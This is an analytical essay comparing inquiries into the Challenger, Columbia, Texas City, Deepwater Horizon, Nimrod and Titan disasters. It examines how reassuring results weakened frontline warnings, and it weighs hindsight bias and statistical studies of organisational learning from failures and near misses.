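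The analysis also reassured some of the people who had been most worried. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who had sent one of the requests, had drafted but never sent an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". By 26 January he had reviewed the last part of the analysis and agreed there was no safety issue. Other engineers agreed the next day, but most still wanted pictures.

The engineers had given up asking for images because managers would approve them only for a "mandatory need". But the engineers needed the images to show that the damage was serious enough to justify taking them. Seventeen years after Challenger, the Board found that managers had again reversed the burden of proof.

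### Vaughan's explanation

Diane Vaughan set out a three-part account of Challenger in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, and applied it to both Challenger and Columbia in *System Effects*.

Normalisation of deviance explains the decisions to keep flying. Every shuttle flight produced faults, so a fault alone was not alarming. After a flight with eroded rings came one or two with none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Very unusual conditions, such as the cold before flight 15, seemed too rare to happen again. Once damage became frequent, its regularity seemed to show that the shuttle was behaving as expected. Each decision to fly made sense to the people making it, and safe landings strengthened their belief that the shuttle was safe to fly.

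Production pressure made it hard for NASA to stop and investigate. The agency depended on Congress for money every year and had promised more flights than it could easily deliver. In Vaughan's account, it always halted flights for a fault it regarded as a clear threat, but would not take the time to study an ambiguous one thoroughly.

Structural secrecy explains why nobody higher up stepped in. Vaughan stresses that nobody hid the problems, since people throughout NASA knew about the O-rings and the foam. But headquarters depended on the project teams for its engineering analysis, and that analysis lost detail as it moved up. The Commission reports that in February 1985 Mulloy received a briefing of 26 charts on the damage from flight 15, and that headquarters saw two charts on it thirteen days later.

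Vaughan also argued that the Commission had put too much blame on individual managers. NASA moved or retired those responsible for the Challenger decision, and seventeen years later different people made much the same mistake. This is a strong argument against blaming a few bad managers, but a weaker one for normalisation being a better explanation than production pressure, because the tight budgets and deadlines had also returned.

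The Board's report is not independent support for Vaughan's theory. She worked on the Board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. That chapter rejects Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette because a player knows he may be about to die and NASA's managers did not. But Feynman's point was that surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. He thought that officials had "fooled themselves", which Vaughan would be unlikely to dispute.

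### Did managers knowingly trade safety for schedule?

In the rival account, managers understood the danger and took the risk anyway to keep to the schedule. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, calls this "amoral calculation" and says it was the conventional view that she set out to dismantle. However, Vaughan came to oppose that view only during her research. She told Times Higher Education that she had been examining what she came to call "alleged" rule violations by managers when the history of earlier decisions led her to normalisation instead.

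The best document for the rival view of Challenger is the Commission's main report, which concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy's remark about April also supports that view.

Many documents record the schedule NASA was working to before the Columbia accident. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. If the flight after STS-112 had been delayed past early December, the station's crew would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. Senior managers told the Board that there had been no undue pressure, but the Board believed the workforce, who said there had been.

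On 21 January, with Columbia in orbit, Ham also emailed her superior that the October argument for flying with foam loss "was lousy then and still is". She had been at the October meeting and had not objected, but the email probably does not show that she had knowingly accepted a bad argument then. Three hours before sending it, she had said at a meeting that she hoped the argument was a good one, and she wrote the email after looking at the slides again.

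Her next actions are harder to explain on either account. She had just seen that the official reassurance was worthless, and the following morning she stopped the imaging. An hour later, she asked colleagues whether they could say that foam was too light ever to do dangerous damage. The head of shuttle integration answered "NO" in capitals, but nothing changed. Her confidence evidently did not depend on the argument in the slides. She may have absorbed it from years of safe landings, as Vaughan would say, or she may have been looking for a reason to keep the next launch on time. The Board thought most of her questions about the foam were really about the next flight.

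The best evidence against the view that managers knowingly traded safety for schedule is how NASA handled other faults. In the summer of 2002, technicians found problems on one shuttle during maintenance, and managers grounded the whole fleet, although they badly needed the time. They were apparently willing to miss dates for a fault that they believed could destroy a shuttle. Days after Columbia was lost, the shuttle programme manager still publicly doubted that foam had caused the accident. By then there was no launch left to protect, though he did have a reputation to defend.

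The documents contain very little evidence that managers expected a crew to die and launched anyway. A milder version of the rival view is that they may have taken on extra risk to keep to the schedule without working out how much. This fits the refusal in October 2002 to class the foam loss as an anomaly, and it is compatible with Vaughan's theory, which already includes production pressure. The Board wrote that small risks of this kind had added up until managers no longer knew the total and were in effect gambling.

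### Scoring the two cases

| Element | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Latent hazard | Yes: joints that let hot gas reach the seals | Yes: foam that broke off the tank |
| Repeated warnings from frontline staff | Yes: in July 1985 and January 1986 | Yes during the flight, but few before it |
| Reassuring result | Yes: 24 safe returns and a test on damaged rings | Yes: two decades of mostly harmless foam strikes, then the damage analysis |
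| Warnings given less weight because of it | Probably | Partly |
| Harm | Yes | Yes |

Challenger scores "probably" on the fourth element because Mulloy used the argument for earlier flights to directly rebut the engineers' warning. He was also worried about how a 53-degree limit would affect the schedule, so the safe flights may not have been decisive.

The evidence from Columbia is more mixed. The Board found no record of growing concern about foam like the one the booster engineers left before Challenger, so there was less of a warning to disregard before the launch. NASA did treat the same fault more lightly as safe flights accumulated. When debris hit the shuttle Atlantis in December 1988, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage the next day, but it did not do this when foam hit Columbia in 2003. However, the 1988 flight was only the second after Challenger, when everyone was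 probably at their most careful. Managers had also just run out of slack in the schedule when they first declined to class a loss of bipod foam as an anomaly, in October 2002.

The clearest case of a reassuring result weakening a warning came on 29 January 2003, when it may already have been too late to matter. William Readdy, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, accepted the military's offer to take images of Columbia, but only if this did not interfere with other work. He explained that the mission's managers had concluded that there was no safety issue. Nobody took the images, and Columbia broke up three days later.

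## Four more inquiries and four kinds of reassurance

Safe flights reassured NASA's managers, as did calculations that made the damage look tolerable. Official inquiries into four later accidents describe reassurance from an injury rate at an oil refinery, a pressure test on a drilling rig, a safety document for a military aircraft and the completed dives of the submersible Titan. People died in all four accidents, so the fifth element of the pattern isn't in doubt. The inquiries support the other elements much less evenly, especially the claim that decision-makers gave warnings less weight because they felt reassured.

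### The injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed into a disposal drum whose stack opened to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers and injuring 180 people.

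BP's managers had received warnings for almost three years. In August 2002, a study of the refinery reported serious concerns about a major accident, because the site had leaked hydrocarbons more than 80 times in two years. Executives in London saw the study. An internal audit in September 2003 found the equipment in poor condition, and the site's leader was disappointed that many of the problems had shown up before. In August 2004, the refinery's process safety manager told its other managers that the site accounted for over 90 per cent of BP's refinery losses from process accidents that year.

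Late in 2004, the refinery's manager commissioned a survey to find out what he called the "brutal facts". Consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people. They found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and told managers that they had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. Workers thought that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about disasters. The refinery's leaders accepted these findings in January 2005 and presented the main ones to two senior BP refining executives in February. On 15 March, eight days before the explosion, a business plan warned that the refinery would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months.

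The reassuring result was the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. In July 2004, the refinery reported its "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. On 17 March 2005, the refinery's manager summarised the Telos findings for his supervisors and told them in the same summary that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

An injury rate mostly measures slips, falls and vehicle accidents, each of which usually hurts one person. A refinery can reduce falls by enforcing the use of harnesses, but that doesn't stop a corroded pipe from leaking. At Texas City, the number of leaks and similar releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, yet the injury rate was at a record low by the end of that period. BP also counted a death as one injury, so the three deaths at the refinery in 2004 could barely change the rate.

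There is unusually direct evidence that this number weakened the warnings. BP's vice-president for health, safety and environment in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which former US secretary of state James Baker chaired, also concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. But the vice-president's explanation may be self-serving, because it is easier to admit to trusting the wrong statistic than to saving money on safety.

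BP was trying to save money. It aimed to cut costs at the refinery by 25 per cent in 1999, and its refining executives called for another 25 per cent budget cut for 2005. The refinery's manager argued that the second cut was too deep and got less than half of it reversed. The Chemical Safety Board listed cost-cutting and production pressure first among its organisational findings. Baker's panel was more cautious, and did not find enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects.

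Managers' pay also linked the injury rate to the budget. In 2003 and 2004, the refinery's bonus scheme weighted cost at 50 per cent and safety at 10 per cent, with the injury rate as the only safety measure. Managers therefore had a reason to pay attention to the rate whether or not they thought it indicated the risk of an explosion. They responded to the warnings largely with programmes to make workers follow rules, which were much more likely to improve the injury rate than the condition of the pipes.

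### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

BP had hired the Deepwater Horizon rig from the drilling company Transocean to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, the crew was preparing to seal the well and leave it until BP wanted to produce oil. The cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out of the well, but it failed, and the blowout that evening killed 11 people.

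The crew had tested the cement a few hours earlier with a negative pressure test. They replaced some of the heavy drilling fluid in the well with liquid too light to hold back the oil and gas, then released the remaining pressure. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows. According to the presidential Oil Spill Commission, the pressure in the drill pipe instead kept coming back and reached 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew tried again on a separate pipe, the kill line, saw no flow for 30 minutes, and accepted this as a pass even though the drill pipe still showed 1,400.

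Both pipes led into the same well, so the two readings should have agreed. The commission thought thick fluid from an earlier step may have clogged the kill line, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*. People on the rig attributed the pressure in the drill pipe to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a closed rubber seal pressed on it and the seal passed the pressure on. The commission's chief counsel considered this implausible on its face, according to *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, a summary from his law firm, Bartlit Beck.

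A colleague recalled that Wyman Wheeler, who supervised the day shift's drilling crew, was convinced something was wrong, but his shift ended. The doubts on the rig lasted an afternoon and part of an evening, and reached the two BP well site leaders, who had the authority to stop work. BP either had no rule requiring the leaders to ask engineers on shore about a confusing result, or did not enforce it.

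The reassuring number at Texas City had little to do with the hazard, but the test on the Deepwater Horizon checked for the hazard directly, and a real pass would have been good evidence that the cement was sound. It correctly indicated that the cement was not sound, and the crew explained the result away. This was easy to do for at least two reasons. The drilling team had already decided, wrongly, that the cementing had gone well, according to the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012). Also, neither the regulator nor the companies had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test, or had formally trained people to do it, so the crew could decide what counted as a pass after seeing the numbers.

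It was reasonable for the crew to suspect the gauge first if they had good grounds for trusting the cement. But an expert who would explain away any amount of pressure can't learn anything from a pressure test. The engineers who studied Columbia's damage reasoned in much the same way when their formula predicted that the foam would go through a tile.

One of BP's well site leaders seems to have believed the explanation. Less than a week after the blowout, he told senior engineers that he thought there was a bladder effect, and BP's vice-president for drilling replied with a string of question marks. The well site leader had a reputation to protect by then, so this is only modest evidence that he believed it on the night. The well was about six weeks behind schedule, which gave everyone a reason to want the test to pass. BP had also recently reorganised its drilling staff, and the chief counsel's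 team thought this had affected decisions. Its report quotes someone at BP who asked "What is my authority?" at the end of a complaint shortly before the blowout.

This accident is a weak example of repeated warnings because the cement was less than a day old and the most persistent warning came from a gauge. It is better evidence that people can interpret a bad result as reassuring when nobody has written down beforehand what would count as a bad result.

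### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister and later a judge, led the official review of the accident.

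The reassurance came from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. BAE Systems prepared the Nimrod safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with the defence company QinetiQ as an adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. He found that BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified" while giving the ministry the impression that the job was complete.

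Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how this assumption shaped the work of the people preparing the safety case, who searched for old design documents in what Haddon-Cave called an archaeological exercise. They were trying to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe rather than looking for gaps in its safety, and a document produced this way mainly shows how much favourable paperwork exists.

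The 30 years were also less reassuring than they sounded. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a consultancy's summary of the review, dates the design flaws behind the loss to 1969, 1979 and 1989, so the fleet had flown with all three for only about half of that time. The later years were harder on the aircraft. In a speech that the Judiciary of England and Wales published as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave mentioned heavy use over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and growing maintenance problems as the ministry kept postponing the fleet's retirement. The 30-year record was therefore weaker evidence about an old Nimrod refuelling over Helmand than about a young one in peacetime.

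It is harder to say who warned about the hot pipe. In November 2004, while BAE was finishing the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake-up call". The RAF knew about the rupture, but officials tended to treat such incidents as one-offs. An RAF team had also warned in 1998 about falling resources and the growing demands of keeping an old aircraft flying, but that warning concerned the whole fleet, and someone could have taken it seriously without looking at the pipe. The review's summary does not describe anyone on the front line who repeatedly warned about the pipe.

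The Nimrod case therefore fits the fourth element poorly, because there was no warning for anyone to discount. The reassurance apparently discouraged the search that might have produced one. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He may be right that the risk was obvious, but he was looking for it after the fire. He also described funding cuts and a major reorganisation at the ministry between 2000 and 2005, and either could have led to a poor safety case even if everyone involved had been nervous about the aircraft.

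### Titan's completed dives

OceanGate treated Titan's dives as proof of its engineering, but Stockton Rush had begun to reject warnings before Titan had made a deep dive. In January 2018, David Lochridge gave Rush a written report on faults in the newly built submersible. OceanGate fired Lochridge, who then filed a whistleblower complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Lochridge objected in particular to carrying people on test dives before the hull had been rigorously pressure-tested. The regulator did not investigate promptly, OceanGate sued him, and he eventually withdrew the complaint because he and his wife wanted the ordeal to end.

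That February, specialists at a submersible conference shared similar worries. More than 20 of them signed a letter urging Rush to follow the industry's safety practices, and he called the person who had started the letter. Titan did not go below 37 metres until the summer, so successful deep dives cannot explain why he dismissed these early warnings.

Titan then reached 4,000 metres without a crew in June 2018, and in December Rush took it to 3,939 metres alone. Each of the hull's acoustic sensors picked up 153 events on that dive. OceanGate announced that the dive had served to "completely validate" the hull's engineering and construction.

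In April 2019, Rush took three people down to 3,760 metres. One of them, who owned and piloted a submersible, heard sharp noises like gunshots from one part of the hull. He emailed Rush to say that the noises suggested a flaw that was getting worse under pressure, and asked how Rush would decide whether to keep diving. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives to collect data and gain experience. OceanGate's director of engineering also warned Rush that the hull was flexing too much, and refused to approve dives to the Titanic.

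These warnings did lead Rush to schedule more tests. During an inspection on 29 May, a pilot shone a light into the gap behind the hull's lining and found a crack. It was about four feet long and extended a third of the way round. The people who doubted OceanGate's "completely validated" hull had been right, and it had lasted less than six months.

Rush's response is hard to explain as honest overconfidence. According to a former director of engineering, Rush wanted to grind out the crack, repair the hull and dive again in three weeks. OceanGate blamed the cancelled expedition on the loss of its support ship and told its customers nothing about the crack. It also had money troubles, as it had lost a $1.1 million sponsorship agreement and some customers wanted refunds that it said it could not consider. In July, it fired the director of engineering who had refused to approve the dives.

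OceanGate built a second hull, and Titan began diving to the Titanic in 2021. The dive numbers carried on from the old hull, so the new hull had made far fewer than 80 dives when Dive 80 ended with the loud bang in 2022. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) criticises OceanGate's flawed analysis of its strain and acoustic data. According to Fox News' *US Coast Guard releases underwater video footage of Titan submersible wreckage*, the board found that layers of the carbon fibre had probably separated after Titan surfaced from Dive 80, and that the hull suffered further damage after Dive 82. OceanGate did not realise that it should retire the hull at once, and Titan imploded on Dive 88.

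A completed dive showed that the hull had been strong enough for that dive, but not how many more it could survive. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate had never made sure that anyone worked this out. If each dive weakens a hull slightly, the hull will return safely every time until it fails, so a long record of safe dives may mean that failure is close. The monitoring system was supposed to warn of failure in advance. OceanGate relied on it heavily but did not analyse its data properly.

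The reassurance probably did more harm after 2021 than before. In 2018, Rush rejected warnings without any deep dives to support him. In 2019, he had deep dives to point to, but the doubters still got extra tests. By Dive 80, he had taken paying customers to the Titanic and back, and many of the people who had argued with him were gone. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate used firings, and the fear of them, to discourage employees from raising concerns. That could explain the weak response to the bang just as well as confidence could.

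### Scoring the four accidents

| Element | Texas City | Deepwater Horizon | Nimrod | Titan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent hazard | Yes: worn-out equipment and an open stack | Yes, but less than a day old: failed cement | Yes: fuel that could leak onto a hot pipe | Yes: a carbon-fibre hull that weakened |
| Repeated warnings from frontline staff | Yes: from 2002 to 2005 | Weak: doubts during one day | Weak: mostly earlier incidents | Yes: in 2018 and 2019, mostly about the first hull |
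| Reassuring result | Yes: a record injury rate | Yes: a bad test result read as a pass | Yes: 30 years of flying, then the safety case | Yes: completed dives |
| Warnings given less weight because of it | Probably | Partly | Not shown | Partly |
| Harm or proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Texas City scores highest on the fourth element because a senior official gave the injury rate as the reason for not intervening, though budget cuts might have produced the same decision. None of the four inquiries shows the same people treating the same warning differently before and after a reassuring result while the budget and deadline stayed the same.

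### What the four kinds of reassurance share

In each case, the reassuring result would probably have looked much the same whether or not the hazard was real. A refinery on the verge of an explosion can have a low injury rate. A crew that blames pressure on a bladder effect can pass a well with failed cement. A team that collects documents to show that an aircraft is safe will probably find enough of them. A hull with a few dives left surfaces just like one with a thousand left.

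These accidents nearly fit the row in the earlier table of hypothetical tests where a pass leaves the risk unchanged. The passes did provide some evidence of safety, since a manager who is careful about harnesses may also be somewhat more careful about pipes, and each successful dive showed that the hull could survive at least one. But this evidence was much weaker than the people relying on it supposed, and gave them little reason to discount a specific warning.

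The people who produced or interpreted the results also stood to gain from favourable ones. Texas City's managers reported the injury rate that helped set their bonuses. BP's well site leaders interpreted a test that the well had to pass before they could finish a late job. BAE had a contract to show that the Nimrod was safe, and Rush judged the dives of a vessel that he had designed, piloted and sold tickets for. Even if they were honest, these incentives made them less likely to ask whether a dangerous system could have given the same result.

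Before the Texas City explosion, BP had been told that injury rates were not a reliable measure of the risk of a major accident. British government investigators reached that conclusion after three incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000. The Chemical Safety Board found that several BP managers, including senior executives, knew little about the lessons of Grangemouth.

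## Hindsight, and records that include the successes

Challenger, Columbia, Texas City, the Deepwater Horizon, the Nimrod and Titan have inquiry reports because people died. Nobody holds an inquiry when an engineer's warning turns out to be wrong, and hardly anyone does when the warning was right but the disaster never happened. This is the strongest objection to using inquiries as evidence about warnings.

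An invented example shows how misleading they could be. Suppose engineers at a group of companies give 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are right. Managers act on half of all the warnings, but are no better than chance at picking the right ones.

| | Managers act | Managers set the warning aside |
|---|---|---|
| Warning is right | 50 | 50, of which 5 lead to an accident |
| Warning is wrong | 450 | 450 |

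The engineers were right a tenth of the time and the managers listened half the time, but someone who read the inquiry reports on the five accidents would find five warnings, all correct and all ignored. That reader could easily conclude that engineers are always right and managers never listen. Engineers at NASA or BP may in reality have been right far more often than a tenth of the time, but inquiries into accidents can't establish that, however thorough they are.

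Investigators also know which part failed before they start looking for warnings about it. If an engine had destroyed Challenger, NASA's loosened rules on cracked turbine blades would look as damning as its record on the O-rings. NASA lost neither shuttle to an engine, so the blades remained a side issue. In an organisation that tracks thousands of faults, someone will probably have written a memo warning about whichever one later causes an accident.

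### What knowing the outcome does to a judgment

In the first of Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average. Others read the same passage plus a sentence saying the British had won, and judged from the passage that the chance had been 57 per cent.

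Fischhoff told other groups that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in one of two kinds of stalemate. Students thought the outcome they read about, true or false, had been more likely than did students who read about no outcome. This happened in all 24 comparisons across four events, with an average increase of 10.8 percentage points.

The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered. One set of students used a seven-point scale to rate the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. They gave it 5.78 if they thought the British had won, 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 if they knew no outcome. This result may matter more for accident inquiries than the shift in probabilities, because investigators must decide which of many memos were important.

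Trying to ignore the outcome helped very little. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. Another group had to guess the answers of students who did not know the outcome, and overshot by 8.7 points. An investigator who sincerely tries to see a decision as the manager saw it will probably make the same mistake. Witnesses can make it too when they recall what they expected. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked later, these people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they thought had happened.

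Part of the change in judgment can be reasonable, because an accident is evidence that the hazard was real. The bias was also fairly modest in these experiments. On average, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it, and only 2.1 per cent of the judgments by students who knew an outcome treated it as having been certain. If accidents have a similar effect, a risk that looked like 5 per cent beforehand would look like about 9 per cent afterwards, which would be too small a change to make a baseless warning seem like an accurate prediction.

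Even this estimate may be too high. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The database records the other two as failures. In one of them, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a combined effect of only 0.12. The two failures may be the same experiment, because both looked for a link with depression and their summaries describe the main result in nearly the same words. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the main doubt is how large it is with this kind of passage.

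### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's history *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) describes the problem from the point of view of the people who missed the warning. She distinguished signals, the intelligence that pointed to the Japanese attack, from noise, the mass of material that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. Anyone could pick out the signals after the attack, but before it a signal was, in words that Fischhoff quotes, "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". He later wrote in *Hindsight bias* that her book strongly influenced his experiments because it showed how hindsight had led people to blame the navy's commander, Husband Kimmel, for missing signals buried in noise.

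An eroded O-ring and a loud bang from a submersible's hull are both signals in Wohlstetter's sense. A seal specialist's memo warning that the ring may fail and kill the crew is different, because the specialist has already separated the signal from the noise. Managers who receive the memo only have to decide whether to believe the specialist, though that can still be difficult if other specialists send equally alarming memos about other parts.

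The American sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that failures in complex systems combine in ways that nobody expects, and he thought that people mostly recognise warnings only after an accident has revealed what they meant. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, contrast Perrow's view that such accidents are probably unavoidable with Turner's view that warning signs nearly always come first and that people can prevent accidents by acting on them. Reason, whose view fell between the two, agreed with Perrow that complex systems contain more latent failures, but thought that people who knew a system well enough could find and monitor them.

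Perrow's view of warnings fits Columbia better than Challenger or Titan. The foam caused little alarm before Columbia's last launch. But Thiokol's engineers had already warned specifically about Challenger's joint, and Titan's early critics had warned about its hull. Neither group needed to foresee an unexpected combination of failures.

### What documents written beforehand can settle

The best reply to the hindsight objection is a document written before the accident. Boisjoly's memo described the danger six months before Challenger's last flight. Knowing the outcome may affect how much weight a reader gives the memo, but it can't have affected what Boisjoly wrote. Lochridge's testimony that he knew Titan's hull would fail is more credible because he wrote down his concerns about the submersible in 2018. The evidence that Wyman Wheeler distrusted the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon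 is weaker because it rests on what a colleague remembered after the blowout.

A warning dated before an accident can still be too general to show much foresight. The business plan at Texas City correctly forecast a death at the refinery, but three people had died there the year before, and almost any fatal accident would have fulfilled the forecast. A warning about one specific kind of failure is much better evidence that its author had found the hazard.

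Documents also record what reassured managers at the time. The tank project manager argued from past safe flights in slides he presented before Columbia's launch, so nobody invented that argument afterwards to explain the decision.

Dated records are still selected by outcome, however. Boisjoly's memo is famous because the joint failed. To judge how much it should have stood out in 1985, someone would have to read it alongside every equally urgent memo that shuttle engineers wrote that year, including those about parts that kept working. Inquiries can therefore show that managers sometimes set aside a specific and correct warning, but not how often similar warnings turn out to be correct.

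### Rocket launches, with the successes included

Researchers can avoid part of the selection problem by studying every operation in an industry, whether or not it failed. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai did this in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), which analysed more than 4,600 orbital launches by organisations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. Of these, 426 failed, or about 9 per cent, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

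Madsen and Desai used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event depend on several things at once, to relate each launch's odds of failure to the organisation's earlier successes and failures. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. Earlier successes seemed to help much less. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) quotes the researchers as finding little "significant organizational learning from success", although they said it might happen in other settings.

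The model also gave less weight to older experience. By its estimates, organisations retained 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures after a year, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, organisations would lose half their knowledge from failures in about six years and half their knowledge from successes in less than eight months. These estimates of knowledge are inferred from failure rates, since nobody tested what the engineers knew.

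Desai used the foam strikes as an illustration, arguing that NASA did little after foam hit a booster in October 2002 because that flight counted as a success. This is close to the idea that a reassuring result makes people less careful, but the launch data support a weaker claim, because an organisation can learn nothing from a success and still be just as careful as before.

A common method for this kind of analysis also has a serious statistical flaw, which is that it finds learning from failure even in random data. Bennett and Snyder showed this in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, and listed Madsen and Desai's study among those that used a similar method. They simulated sets of 1,000 trials, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of earlier results. The usual analysis tended to show, wrongly, that past failures made another failure less likely and that past successes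 made failure more likely.

Suppose, for example, that a rocket succeeds five times, fails, succeeds eight more times and fails again. The first failure comes after five successes and the second after thirteen. Each failure ends a stretch of launches, so it comes when the number of earlier successes is the highest in that stretch. An analysis that compares launches with the same number of earlier failures will therefore associate more earlier successes with a higher chance of failure. But the failure rate isn't really rising over time, so to offset this, the analysis has to estimate that past failures lower the chance of failure, which looks like learning.

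These false results also look statistically significant far too often. The standard significance test assumes that the influence of old results fades, but the running totals of successes and failures permanently include every chance result.

Bennett and Snyder said that this did not necessarily refute the earlier studies, because other features of those studies may have reduced the problem. One such feature might be that Madsen and Desai gave older experience less weight. But the error favours the earlier studies' conclusions, because it makes failure look more instructive than it is and can hide real learning that came from success.

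Bennett and Snyder also tested real data on liver transplants in the United States. By the usual method, centres appeared to learn significantly from patients' deaths, but the effect was about twice as large in random data built to resemble the transplants. They then used a method without these faults on about 112,000 transplants. After a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre had about a 1.8 per cent chance of dying that soon, compared with 1.1 per cent normally. That estimate is imprecise, and temporary problems at a hospital could cause both deaths, but the result gives no sign that hospitals learned from the first one. The figures of 89 and 34 per cent for rockets are therefore less reliable than they look.

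### Near misses at airlines

Airlines have too few accidents to learn from accidents alone. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, used US data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines also became safer after near misses. They mostly compared each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between airlines would not distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses with no clear sign of serious danger.

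According to Madsen in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learn from a near miss if it falls into a recognised category that has caused accidents before. The researchers cite Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 as an example of what airlines may miss. In March 2000 its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The aircraft crashed through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. This kind of approach had worked before, and investigators thought it would probably have worked again on a longer runway.

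The result fits the idea that people find harmless outcomes reassuring, but the near misses that airlines neglected may instead have contained little useful information, in which case it was sensible not to change much. To show that airlines had missed something important, researchers would need to find that these events predicted later accidents. The Burbank example can't establish this, because the researchers chose it after the crash.

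Inquiries lack records that include the successes. A month of monitoring at four US airports came much closer to providing one, because it covered every encounter between aircraft on the ground, including the harmless ones. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Encounters between aircraft | Within three seconds of a possible collision | Rate per 100,000 encounters |
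|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy, New York | 148,883 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30.4 |
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8.3 |

Atlanta had the most close calls, and Madsen and colleagues asked whether this meant the airport was more dangerous or people there were better at handling aircraft close together. Once the number of encounters is taken into account, that question applies more to Memphis, although five close calls are too few to say much. Because there were no collisions, the data can't answer the question for either airport.

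### Thirty-three studies of normalised deviance

The review by Sedlar and colleagues is the broadest collection of research on normalisation of deviance in hazardous industries. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 publications and kept 33. Fourteen were about healthcare, and the rest covered fields such as oil and gas, railways, aviation and firefighting. They left out four studies that discussed only the shuttle disasters, so the collection extends beyond Vaughan's cases.

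Some of these studies contain first-hand evidence. Experienced pilots told interviewers that they had got used to the risks of flying in bad weather, and they took more risks than less experienced pilots. Train drivers described journeys on which they never got clear of caution signals, and these signals had largely lost their value as warnings. Several other publications argue that a new safety device can itself reassure people, because they treat it as a solution rather than a backup and then skip older precautions.

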